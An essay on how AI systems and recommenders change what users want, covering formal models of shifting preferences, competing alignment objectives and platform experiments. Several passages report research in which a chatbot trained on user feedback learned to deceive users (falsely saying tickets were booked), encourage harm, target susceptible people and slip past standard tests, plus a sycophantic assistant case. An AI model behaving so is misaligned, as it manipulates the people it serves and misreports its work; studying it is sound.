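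A defender of parity could answer that the medieval Church had all three features. It reached most of a continent, its practices had outlasted many rivals, and few worshippers could read the texts it interpreted for them. This is a good reply to the claim that AI influence is different in kind. But it hardly shows that combining these features is safe, since many people came to think that the Church needed competitors and that worshippers needed Bibles they could read.

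Not all AI systems have this combination, either. The Cosmos Institute distinguishes technologies that extend a person's judgment from those that arrange her options, imitate her judgment or replace it. It also observes that people usually ask a chatbot for a recommendation, whereas a recommender system supplies one unasked. Koralus wants AI agents that ask people good questions and leave the conclusions to them. Such agents would have much less of the combined power that worries Yeung if many different companies made them.

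Rini worries instead that chatbots give in too easily. Rini draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched Swiss children play marbles and found that they followed the rules better once they had helped make them. Piaget concluded that people learn to govern themselves by exchanging reasons with others, and that having someone to order about weakens this ability. Chatbots largely do as they are told, so Rini fears that years of commanding them will make people worse at governing their own impulses. Similarly, *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) points out that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position of its own in the world. It has no free time to protect, for example, so it has no reason to object when its user's demands become unreasonable.

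This would be a real difference from friendship, but so far it is a prediction, and boys playing marbles are weak evidence for what will happen to adults who use chatbots. Rini's remedy is to ask a chatbot for its reasons, invite it to disagree and argue back. Rini answers the objection that this exposes people to manipulation by saying that anyone who visits a car showroom is a target too, and that a target need not become a victim. A defender of parity would give the same advice about dealing with any persuasive stranger.

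### Is the preference worthless, or only the influence wrong?

These features could count against a preference, or only against whoever produced it. Susser and colleagues place the harm of manipulation in the process of deciding rather than its outcome. They imagine a well-meaning manipulator who secretly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man is healthier, but he no longer understands his own behaviour. He has a complaint against the manipulator, but it would be odd for him to give up exercise because of it.

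Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, go further and argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. In their example, Cordula uses an app called Breakthrough, which reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question habits that come from social convention. She stops seeing several old friends, trains for a triathlon and approves of the change. Klenk and Hancock think both that she meets the leading philosophical conditions for autonomy and that the app has manipulated her. The example isn't quite convincing, because Cordula wanted an app that would do this and it seems to have hidden very little from her. Susser and colleagues could deny that it manipulated her.

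Brenda, an imaginary widow in Swansea, is a clearer case. She downloads an app to learn a little Welsh, and it pairs her with a fellow learner called Huw, who says he will give up if she misses a day. The company invented Huw because guilt kept people subscribed. Three years later, Brenda reads novels in Welsh, sings in a Welsh choir and wants the council to answer her letters in Welsh. Then a newspaper reveals that Huw was never real.

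The company lied to Brenda and exploited her loneliness, and it owes her at least an apology and her money back. The lie gave her two preferences. Her wish to keep Huw from giving up was no guide to what she should do, since there was nobody to help, and she drops it at once. She still loves Welsh after learning the truth. She has had three years to find out whether she enjoys the language, she can stop whenever she likes, and she has made friends through it. The council would also wrong her if it refused to write to her in Welsh because a company had tricked her into learning it.

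Graff's account of the wrong helps explain how this is possible. Graff compares platforms that put people's autonomy at risk with whoever is responsible for asbestos in a building. Exposing people to asbestos is wrong whether or not any particular person falls ill, and the exposure doesn't show that they all have cancer. Similarly, X could have wronged everyone whose judgment it carelessly put at risk, including people whose opinions never changed. A regulator can act on that general risk, but Martin's sister still has to listen to his arguments to know what to make of his views on crime.

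The three features therefore give more reason to condemn an influencer than to discount a preference. They can make a preference weaker evidence of what is good for someone, especially while it is new and she has had no chance to test it, but they hardly weaken her claim to other people's respect. It also matters little here that software was involved. If Huw had been a real man who only pretended to be about to give up, because he liked practising with Brenda, he would owe her an apology too, and she would still be entitled to receive her letters in Welsh.

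## Which preferences should an AI serve when it can change them?

Brenda's council only has to decide which language to write to her in. Her app has a harder problem, because it can change what she wants as well as serve it. It will give her short lessons if it serves her original wish for a little Welsh, but inventing Huw may work better if the aim is to give her whichever preferences are easiest to keep satisfied.

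*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. It begins with a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant can't obey both requests. It could also soothe her worries about her health until she no longer minds what she eats. She would then be easier to satisfy, and would sincerely say she was satisfied.

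### A model in which wants can change

AI researchers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays fixed, so this model can't represent a person whose preferences change.

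Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world, each written s.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, each written θ.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take, including doing nothing.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
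- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

A cognitive state includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate the three. If Ruth rates gardening more highly after hearing about a cheap course, the model may record a new θ, just as it would if her values had changed.

By the standards of a given θ, a policy π is worth

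EU_θ(π) = E[Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)]

where the sum runs over the number of steps the AI plans for, called its horizon, H. Anyone in any cognitive state can score any step, including steps that happen when they have become someone quite different. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach. The AI then can't work out what to do until somebody has decided whose scores count.

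### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if his AI system shows him some, he comes to believe them. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to disliking them. He would score each step as follows.

| | The AI leaves Bob alone | The AI shows Bob conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By his original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| By his altered preferences | −100 | +100 |

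The original Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he has become a believer, while the altered Bob wants the AI always to show it. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first exposure scores −100, because he is still his original self, and each later one scores +100. Over two steps, leaving him alone gives 10 + 10 = 20 and converting him gives −100 + 100 = 0, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so the AI converts him. Over H steps, the AI compares 10H for leaving him alone with 100H − 200 for converting him, which at a hundred steps is 1,000 against 9,800.

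Carroll and colleagues point out that concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist requires two assumptions: that we can add up satisfaction over time, and that we can compare the scores of different selves on one scale. Both assumptions are controversial. Letting the original Bob lower his score until it outweighed all the later ones wouldn't help, because the altered Bob could then raise his, and so on without end.

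An AI that maximizes the sum of momentary satisfaction can even override a preference that never changes. Suppose flattery cheers a man up so much that he rates everything 20 points higher, though in either mood he would rather do without it. In his ordinary mood he gives 5 to a step without flattery and 0 to a step with it, and in his flattered mood he gives 25 and 20. Over ten steps, his ratings total 50 if the AI never flatters him, and 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185 if it flatters him nine times and then stops. The AI therefore flatters him.

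### Earlier, later and better selves

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue, which differ mainly in which preferences they use to score each step. They test the objectives on Bob's case and on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the second, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If it did, he would find that he hated the life, and would score each further step of it at −10.

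| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to the would-be poet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Converts him if H is 3 or more | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a believer | Pushes him into poetry |
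| Natural-shift | Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained | The person's at each moment, if the AI hasn't altered their course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | Those of one chosen self | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a believer | Pushes him into poetry |
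| Unanimous | Every self he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Judging by final preferences leaves the AI free to shape the preferences it will be judged by, though the approach has some appeal because people often see things more clearly in hindsight. Even with a horizon of one step, converting Bob scores 100, because he judges the exposure after it has changed him, while leaving him alone scores only 10. In the poet's case, the AI stops pushing just before the end, so that he longs to write again when he gives his verdict. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because people compare finished answers that have already had a chance to persuade them.

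Initial preferences look safer because nothing the AI does to Bob later can change the scores, but an AI that serves someone's initial preferences can still change him. In the poet's case, the AI gets him to write, which makes him hate writing. It then keeps him writing for as long as it runs, because it gives authority to his old ambition even though he no longer wants that life.

The other danger of serving initial preferences is lock-in. If Bob was already a believer when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would win him back if he drifted away. Asking him again periodically might not end the lock-in, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he will say he wants to remain one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its patient's wishes while he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking might keep encouraging that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question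 it.

Existing assistants have a milder version of this fault, though nobody designed them to have it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on computer-generated conversation histories spanning months, in which life events changed users' preferences. Every model chose outdated preferences more often than random mistakes would explain. The users had mentioned the events but had not said how their preferences changed. For example, a new father might mention the baby but not that he no longer enjoys late concerts.

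The natural-shift objective avoids freezing people as they were, because it follows the preferences they would have developed without the AI. It still handles the poet's case badly, because without the AI he would have gone on longing to write without ever writing a line, so the objective gives his longing full authority. It also gives no credit when an AI improves someone's preferences. If an AI tutor gives a girl a love of algebra she wouldn't otherwise have had, the objective gives that love no weight.

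Under the constrained objective, the AI may please people as much as it can, provided their preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects both Bob and the poet, but it is very restrictive. A therapy chatbot couldn't help a woman stop hating her sister unless she would have stopped anyway. In most of the examples, the AI could satisfy this objective only by doing nothing.

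A developer could instead choose one self as the right judge. The best-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, appeals to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The results will be good if the developer chooses well, but the model doesn't show how to choose, and nobody can ask an ideally informed Bob what he wants. The AI can also change even a well-chosen self. For example, if the developer privileges the poet's ambition, the AI will turn him into someone who doesn't have it.

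### How far ahead the AI looks

Bob was safe as long as the AI looked no more than two steps ahead, which suggests keeping its horizon short. A short horizon prevents some kinds of influence, because an AI can't learn to carry out a month-long campaign if its training rewards only the next minute. It also removes the incentive for other kinds, since changing someone's preferences takes time that the AI could have used to satisfy his existing ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about long horizons in a simple deterministic setting. Suppose an AI can make one permanent change to a person's preferences, and the changed person would in the long run be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one could be. An AI that maximizes the sum of momentary satisfaction will then make the change if its horizon is long enough.

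Yet a myopic AI, which considers only the next step, will serve clickbait because it ignores the disappointment that follows the click. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. More recently, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports that a recommender trained on the value of a whole session was less likely than one trained to predict the next interaction to retrieve items that turned out badly over the session. But some effects take longer than a session to appear. Someone can enjoy an evening of crime videos and notice only months later that she has stopped going out after dark.

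Lengthening the horizon may also replace one bad influence with another. A recommender might learn to avoid clickbait but then learn to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and leave open whether real systems have found such strategies.

It isn't always clear how far ahead a system looks, either. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The prediction depended on everything that happened later in the session, including the system's own later choices, even though choosing one video at a time made the system seem myopic. Carroll and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results leads to the same policy as planning the whole session in advance.

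*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a person who decides rationally whether to open a recommended item but then stays on it impulsively. How well she can train the recommender to serve her real interests depends on how much she cares about later recommendations relative to the current one. The people who most need a better feed may therefore be the least able to train the recommender to provide it.

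### Giving every possible self a veto

The remaining objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, doesn't choose between selves at all. An AI may adopt a policy only if every θ the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

Even when a policy passes, the AI must avoid it if another policy would be better for one self and no worse for any other.

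The rule works well when the selves disagree about what is best but agree about what is worst. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade Taylor to prefer either career. But the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that staying undecided is worse than either career, so the AI may encourage Taylor to choose.

Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul have defended a weaker standard for nudges, under which a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Converting Bob would meet that standard, because the converted Bob would judge himself better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew therefore suggested that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it happens, and the unanimous rule extends his idea to long series of actions.

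Pettigrew's condition depends on the preferences of two selves, whereas the unanimous rule depends on those of every self the AI could produce, including ones it doesn't intend to produce. If an AI tutor could turn a boy into someone who despised learning, that possible self's objection would be enough to rule out algebra lessons. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as an AI gains more ways of changing people. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings it would permit only inaction, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

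Kanwal and Tran mainly object that the rule is too cautious, and they say that inaction always satisfies it. That isn't quite right, because inaction fails whenever all the selves would welcome something better, as Taylor's would. But such cases are probably uncommon, so the objection still has force.

Their alternative is to let the AI pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict between layers of her preferences, such as her urges and her values. Another caps how dissatisfied she would be with the whole process, judged by the preferences she ends up with. Bob's conversion could easily satisfy both, since he may be more single-minded than he used to be and he looks back on it with gratitude. A further limit, on how far the AI may shift anyone's preferences, would rule out his conversion if it were strict enough, but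 it might then rule out a good teacher's influence as well, so somebody still has to decide how strict to make it.

### Corruption and education

Carroll and colleagues' strongest evidence that no formula can make this decision is a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. While tired, she gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and then gives +100 to nudges and −100 to being left alone.

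Many people would think that Diana's trainer did her a favour and that Bob's AI system corrupted him. Others would say that the trainer should respect a tired woman's wish for peace. The scores, the actions and the way each action changes the person are identical in the two cases, so anyone who judges the cases differently has to rely on something else. The same structure also fits an ordinary example of education, in which a boy of ten hates the violin, his teacher makes him practise, and at fifteen he is glad she did and wants more lessons. Under an objective that depends only on this structure, the violin teaching and Bob's conversion are either both acceptable or both unacceptable.

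One objection is that the model leaves out what matters, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this omission. A developer could add facts about how the influence worked, such as whether the AI lied to Bob or whether Diana could switch the trainer off. The tests of manner, disclosure and freedom require these facts, and adding them could make it possible to distinguish the cases mathematically. But somebody would have to decide which facts to add and how heavily to penalize a lie. Asking Bob wouldn't settle this, since his answer would depend on which preferences he had when asked.

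The result leaves room for hope, because it shows that ratings alone can't separate good influence from bad, not that nothing can. A friend who got Diana off the sofa and kept Bob away from the conspiracy theories could tell good influence from bad despite the identical scores, because she knows that exercise does most people good and that the theories are false. Neither fact appears in the table. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

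An AI assistant has a harder job than this friend because it may serve Bob, Diana and the poet, along with thousands of people whose cases nobody has thought about. A developer can choose a suitable objective for any one of them, but it is much harder to write a single objective that suits them all. In these comparisons, each of the eight objectives either rewarded some influence that seems wrong or ruled out nearly all influence.

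### What training on user feedback rewards

Bob's scores are invented, so they can show what an AI would gain by changing someone but not whether real training methods would lead it to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small language model on conversations that the users had rated highly or poorly. At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all conversations. By the end, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, agreeing with extreme political opinions, and telling people that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

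In one of their settings, which closely resembles Bob's case, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows that ordinary training can teach a chatbot to change people first and then collect their approval.

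The chatbot could also learn which users to do this to. When only 2% of the users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to give it to them and to give everyone else sensible advice. The experiment made this fairly easy, because the background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on their therapist. Real users don't come with such notes, though someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may have told it similar things about themselves.

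Adding ordinary safety training did little to fix the problem. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes left the chatbot with subtler forms of manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often failed to detect the change.

The finding doesn't depend much on the particular model, because training on any signal reinforces whatever raises it, and one way to raise a person's ratings is to influence the person. Experiments with simulated users can't show how far a chatbot could change real people in this way.

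*Position* (2026) argues that commercial products are under the same pressure. Agreeing with users and accepting their framing immediately feels supportive, so training reinforces it. Companies rarely measure what happens to users months later, and would find it hard to turn the results into a training signal. The paper's main example is an account of a user whose speculative late-night chat grew over several days into an all-consuming story. The assistant sustained a sense of progress and urgency while the user's eating and sleep got worse. This is a single case, but the flattering GPT-4o update and users' ratings of their conversations with Claude support the same conclusion.

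Giving up user ratings wouldn't remove the risk. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour from novels and other training text, and that an authoritative tone can lead paid raters to approve wrong answers. But paid raters usually have no personal stake in the conversations they judge, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the user, in whatever frame of mind the reply has left her. A developer who trains on that rating gives authority to preferences the chatbot may have just produced, even if unintentionally.

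## What an AI can infer from preferences it helped to create

Malcolm, an imaginary proofreader, asks his AI assistant for some music to work to. It plays a slow ambient track, and he lets it run to the end. How strongly this suggests he likes ambient music depends on what the assistant did to keep him listening.

Suppose 30% of the assistant's users already liked ambient music. When the track plays in a mixed playlist, 80% of them let it finish, as do 20% of the other users. If Malcolm finishes it, the probability that he already liked such music rises from 0.30 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. But suppose the assistant announces that the track is perfect for concentration and hides the skip button, so that 90% of those who like ambient music finish it and 70% of the others do too. The probability then rises only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 0.36. The assistant can infer less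 about what Malcolm wanted beforehand when it pushes him harder to listen.

He may also have come to like the music along the way. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to know whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. In their slides for *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022), they go further and say it is impossible to know whether a system serves people well or has altered them to fit. That is too pessimistic about groups of people, because a company can compare users it has influenced with users it hasn't.

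Such a comparison shows how much of a preference the system caused, but not how much authority the preference has. For example, a smoker's assistant did not cause his craving for cigarettes, but the craving is still a poor guide to what the assistant should order for him.

### Thirty points from promotion, ten that last

Suppose the company runs an experiment. For a month, the assistant promotes ambient music to 1,000 randomly chosen users and gives another 1,000 a random mix. The company surveys both groups, has the assistant stop choosing their music for a month, explains to everyone how the assistant had chosen, and then repeats the survey.

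| Share who say they like ambient music | Promotion group | Comparison group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a month of listening | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| After a month's pause and the explanation | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The music was assigned at random, so the promotion caused the 30-point difference. Ten of those points remained after both the pause and the explanation. With groups of this size, the margin of error on those ten points is about four points either way. With 100 people in each group, it would be about 13 points, and the company couldn't rule out that none of the effect had lasted.

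As with Martin and X's feed, an AI can infer little about one person from the average. At most half of the 600 people who liked ambient music after the promotion would have liked it after a random mix, and Malcolm may or may not be one of them.

The comparison group was influenced too, because a random mix also introduces people to music. Ashton and Franklin criticise an earlier proposal by Micah Carroll and others that treats the changes people undergo with random recommendations as natural. If the company had compared its promotion with a month of silence, or a month with a friend's record collection, it might have found that promotion caused 40 points, or 15.

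### What platforms have managed to separate

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate users' tastes from the effect of recommendations at Netflix, where most of them worked. Their model of what two million users watched gives a title a bonus when Netflix recommends it, which the usual formula for revealed preference does not. They then compared people to whom Netflix recommended a title with an average user to whom it did not. About 51% of the gap in their chances of watching the title came from the first group's existing inclination to watch it, 7% from the boost a recommendation would give with anyone, and 42% from the extra boost it gives with the people Netflix picks.

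About half of the gap reflects people's own taste, but the model estimates that taste from what each user has watched before. Years of earlier recommendations influenced that history, just as X's algorithm influenced whom people followed, so subtracting the effect of tonight's recommendation doesn't recover the taste a user would have had without Netflix.

Randomised experiments have limits too. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform made these clips more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, boosting at most one clip per user. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% compared with everyone else's. Eight weeks after the campaign, it was still 3.6% higher.

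Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment, and that these users' reactions to the clips revealed an existing demand for it. The recommender then changed their feeds, adding games, anime and sport in particular. Consistent with this, the categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos gained most. However, users also became more likely to watch whatever the feed offered, in almost every category, and Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the clips made people like the platform more. Even with 200,000 users and random assignment, they could not determine whether the campaign had revealed a preference or created one.

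Even if the demand was latent, that isn't in itself a good reason to satisfy it. Someone can have a real, long-standing taste for celebrity videos and still want to be asleep at three in the morning. What the recommender learned from the user's reaction to a bedtime message helped keep her up.

### Why the ten points may deserve weight

If the music assistant discounted every preference it had caused, it would discard the ten points that lasted along with the twenty that faded. The hundred or so extra listeners have heard enough of the music to judge it, know how the company chose it, and still like it after a month without promotion.

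*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people often need experience to discover what they value, and that what they can learn depends on how the experience is arranged. In its model, people learn most when they try one good alone, and little when they always experience several things together. If Malcolm hears ambient music only in an empty house with his phone off, he may not know whether he likes the music or the quiet. Listening to it in different places for a month could teach him more than a random mix that plays an ambient track twice a week. Some of the 70% in the comparison group who don't like ambient music may never have listened to it properly.

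The ten points are therefore fair evidence of what suits these people, and a good reason to play them ambient music when they want something to work to. They are a much weaker reason to promote it to the next thousand users, because a month of bluegrass, which wasn't tested, might have had a lasting effect of twenty points.

Because the pause and the explanation came together, the company can't tell which of them removed the other twenty points. To find out, it would need more groups that got only one of the two. The fading also doesn't prove that the liking was false, since people tire of records they have enjoyed.

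A preference can also last for bad reasons. Habits and addictions may last through a month's pause, and in the experiments with biased writing assistants, people kept their shifted opinions even after researchers told them about the bias. The company also wrote the explanation, and could have tested several versions and used the one that lost it the fewest listeners.

### Asking people what they want to want

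Ashton and Franklin write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it", because they think it can't distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. They want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like them would benefit him, but one that deepened somebody's guilty pleasure might not benefit that person.

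Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people care about how their preferences change. Malcolm might be glad to widen his taste by listening to new things, but object to an assistant that changed it without his noticing. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could forecast how a recommendation would change the user and ask her first, much as film ratings warn people before they watch. It could also tell her what it thinks she likes, for instance 1970s musicals, and let her say if it has mistaken a passing phase for a lasting taste.

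This would help with Malcolm, because his answer could distinguish him from a user who resents the whole exercise. But a forecast for a single track would nearly always be that it will change little. He could agree to each of three hundred tracks without agreeing to their combined effect on him over the month, so the assistant would have to ask about the month as a whole.

Meta-preferences can also change. Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences, but concede that a recommender could alter them first and then obtain consent that looks proper. Meta-preferences can also conflict with ordinary preferences. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong preference, which seems right for someone who loves darts and faintly wishes he liked opera. They give no rule for stronger meta-preferences, and an AI couldn't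 derive one from a record of how he spends his evenings.

### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to judge a change in preferences by how it happened. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a set of essays that includes Ammann's *Premise one* (2023), asks AI developers to make sure that their systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends largely on how far the person directs the change herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, a person comes to love jazz legitimately if she suspects there is something in it and goes to concerts until she hears it, but not if a cult drugs her and drills her into loving it.

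An assistant has an advantage here because its logs can show whether it told Malcolm the truth about the music and whether he could skip a track, even if they can't show what he would have liked without the assistant. The approach also rules out lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) likewise warns that tying people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. It adds that people are likely to trust an assistant more when it fits them well, which gives the assistant more influence over them.

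Ammann's criterion gives its clearest answers in easy cases, such as the cult, which people would condemn without a theory. Malcolm's case is roughly like one that Ammann finds neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, in which a recommender feeds a person jazz videos until they become obsessed. Malcolm could have skipped any track, but he was checking a contract and barely noticed the music. An AI cannot infer from his log whether that freedom, which he never thought of using, made the change his own, because the answer depends on what freedom requires.

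### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as information about what matters. They think an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role, not to satisfy Malcolm's preferences. They argue that developers already do something like this without saying so. The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether the answers are helpful or truthful, not which answers they would enjoy.

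Their good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants or assume that her preference in one setting carries over to another. It helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It lets her values grow through exploration and reflection but doesn't manipulate her, and it takes other people's interests into account. For a music assistant, such standards might include a limit on how often it plays one style and a rule against claiming that a track improves concentration unless it does.

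This proposal's great merit is that the assistant can't loosen its standards by changing Malcolm's preferences. Even if he comes to adore ambient music, he still had a right not to be misled about it. Under a system that only served his preferences, his enthusiasm would excuse any method used to produce it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards, on terms that none could reasonably reject. Where people can't agree, they suggest relying on what people would agree to, or letting each party run its own system as long as it does little harm to others. Malcolm's choice of headphones harms nobody, so he could have his own assistant. That assistant would still need a standard for how it may influence him, and "do not manipulate" leaves open whether a month of promotion counts as manipulation. The people negotiating may also have formed their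 views with AI assistants, although a public negotiation at least exposes those views to criticism.

The assistant must still work out what music he likes, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. Their standards govern what it may do with the answer, but they don't make the 60% any easier to interpret.

### Limits on how far preferences may move

Constructive alignment is Kanwal and Tran's name for governing how an AI influences its users' preferences. Their limit on how far it may shift those preferences applies to the distance between the preferences a person would have under the AI's policy π and those she would have under a baseline policy π₀:

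Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ stands for her preferences at time t, E for the expected value, and d for some measure of distance. The gap at each step may not exceed a set size, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a fixed limit.

As a rough illustration, let the share of users who like ambient music stand in for θ, and let each survey be a step. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the promotion exceeds a budget of 20. But the choice of baseline is open. Kanwal and Tran say that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an AI in education. If the company compared its assistant with a radio presenter whose listeners scored 50% and then 38%, the gaps would be 10 and 2, and the same promotion would be within budget at 12 points.

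The formula also compares averages. A policy that made a moderate drinker equally likely to give up alcohol or to drink twice as much would not change his expected drinking, so a rule based on that average would permit it, though a rule based on a different measure might not.

Other rules deal with the direction of a change, which a distance does not measure. An AI may not add to the factual errors behind a person's preferences, which would rule out a false claim about concentration. Kanwal and Tran also think that requirements should become stricter as a system gains influence over people. They admit that a baseline without AI is a poor guide when someone is already heading into addiction, since protecting her from influence would then protect the addiction. They leave others to set the baseline and the limits, which they describe as partly moral choices that their framework makes explicit.

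### The judgment missing from the data

All four proposals therefore need someone to decide what matters: whose wishes take priority, what counts as directing a change, what a good assistant owes its user, or how far is too far. One might hope that a learner could pick up these judgments from people too, given enough data.

Franklin and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that limits this hope. Without normative assumptions, we can't infer both what people prefer and how rational they are from their behaviour. This is because the standard formula for revealed preference depends only on the product of β (how rational a person is) and U (how much they value an option). Take a man who values ambient music at 1 and silence at 0, and whose β is 2. He puts the music on 88% of the time. So does a man who values it at −1 and whose β is −2, so he tends to choose whatever he likes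 less. The second man is implausible, but we know that from common sense and not from his listening record. Less absurd versions of the problem are common. For example, someone who scrolls through videos late at night may love them or be unable to stop.

Asking people helps, but somebody must then decide when their answers outweigh their behaviour. Philosophers and economists often appeal to what a person would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people think they are most themselves when they are excited, and would not want their calm preferences to decide how they live.

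The objection defeats the idea that a learner could find a neutral measure of authority in its users' data, but the data is still useful. A patient can't learn from a cholesterol test whether a longer life is worth changing her diet for, but she would be foolish to decide without it. Similarly, the ambient music experiment can't settle whether the ten points deserve weight, but it does show that only a third of the effect remained after the promotion ended, which matters to anyone who thinks a taste should outlast its promotion.

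Before running the experiment, the company could state its assumption, for instance that a taste counts as a user's own if it survives a month's pause. Users and critics could then challenge the assumption. If the company waited for the results, it could choose whichever standard favoured its promotion.

### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

An AI that can't determine how much authority a preference has can still act so that its mistakes do little harm. Kanwal and Tran propose that the less certain an AI is about what someone wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

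Asking is the easiest precaution, but the wording matters. Ashton and Franklin describe an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded answers, and participants often changed their views to match. If the assistant tells Malcolm that he seems to love ambient music, it may be promoting the music again. Asking "What would you like to hear?" is safer. An assistant that asks this every morning will become a nuisance, though, and people who are tired of a question tend to give whichever answer ends it fastest.

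Waiting shows whether a taste lasts, but it also withholds something from people who really want it. Going without ambient music for a month is a small loss, and the company could spare most users by pausing it for only a random sample. But losing Mateo for that long might seriously hurt Sandra, and it would be a poor way to find out whether she was lonely. A pause can also change what people want, since a taste that needs practice may fade without it.

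The assistant could keep options open by continuing to play Malcolm some soul and some string quartets, and by choosing one track in ten at random. He would hear a few things he disliked, but he would have something to compare the ambient music with, and the assistant would have some evidence that depended less on its earlier guesses about him. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending entirely at random would cut engagement on Netflix by 16%, so a small random share should reduce it much less.

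The precaution of keeping people's options open does more harm with goals than with taste in music, because some good things are available only to people who give up the alternatives. To learn the cello, a person has to favor it over other instruments. A married couple would be right to switch off an assistant that reminded them every year of other people they might have met.

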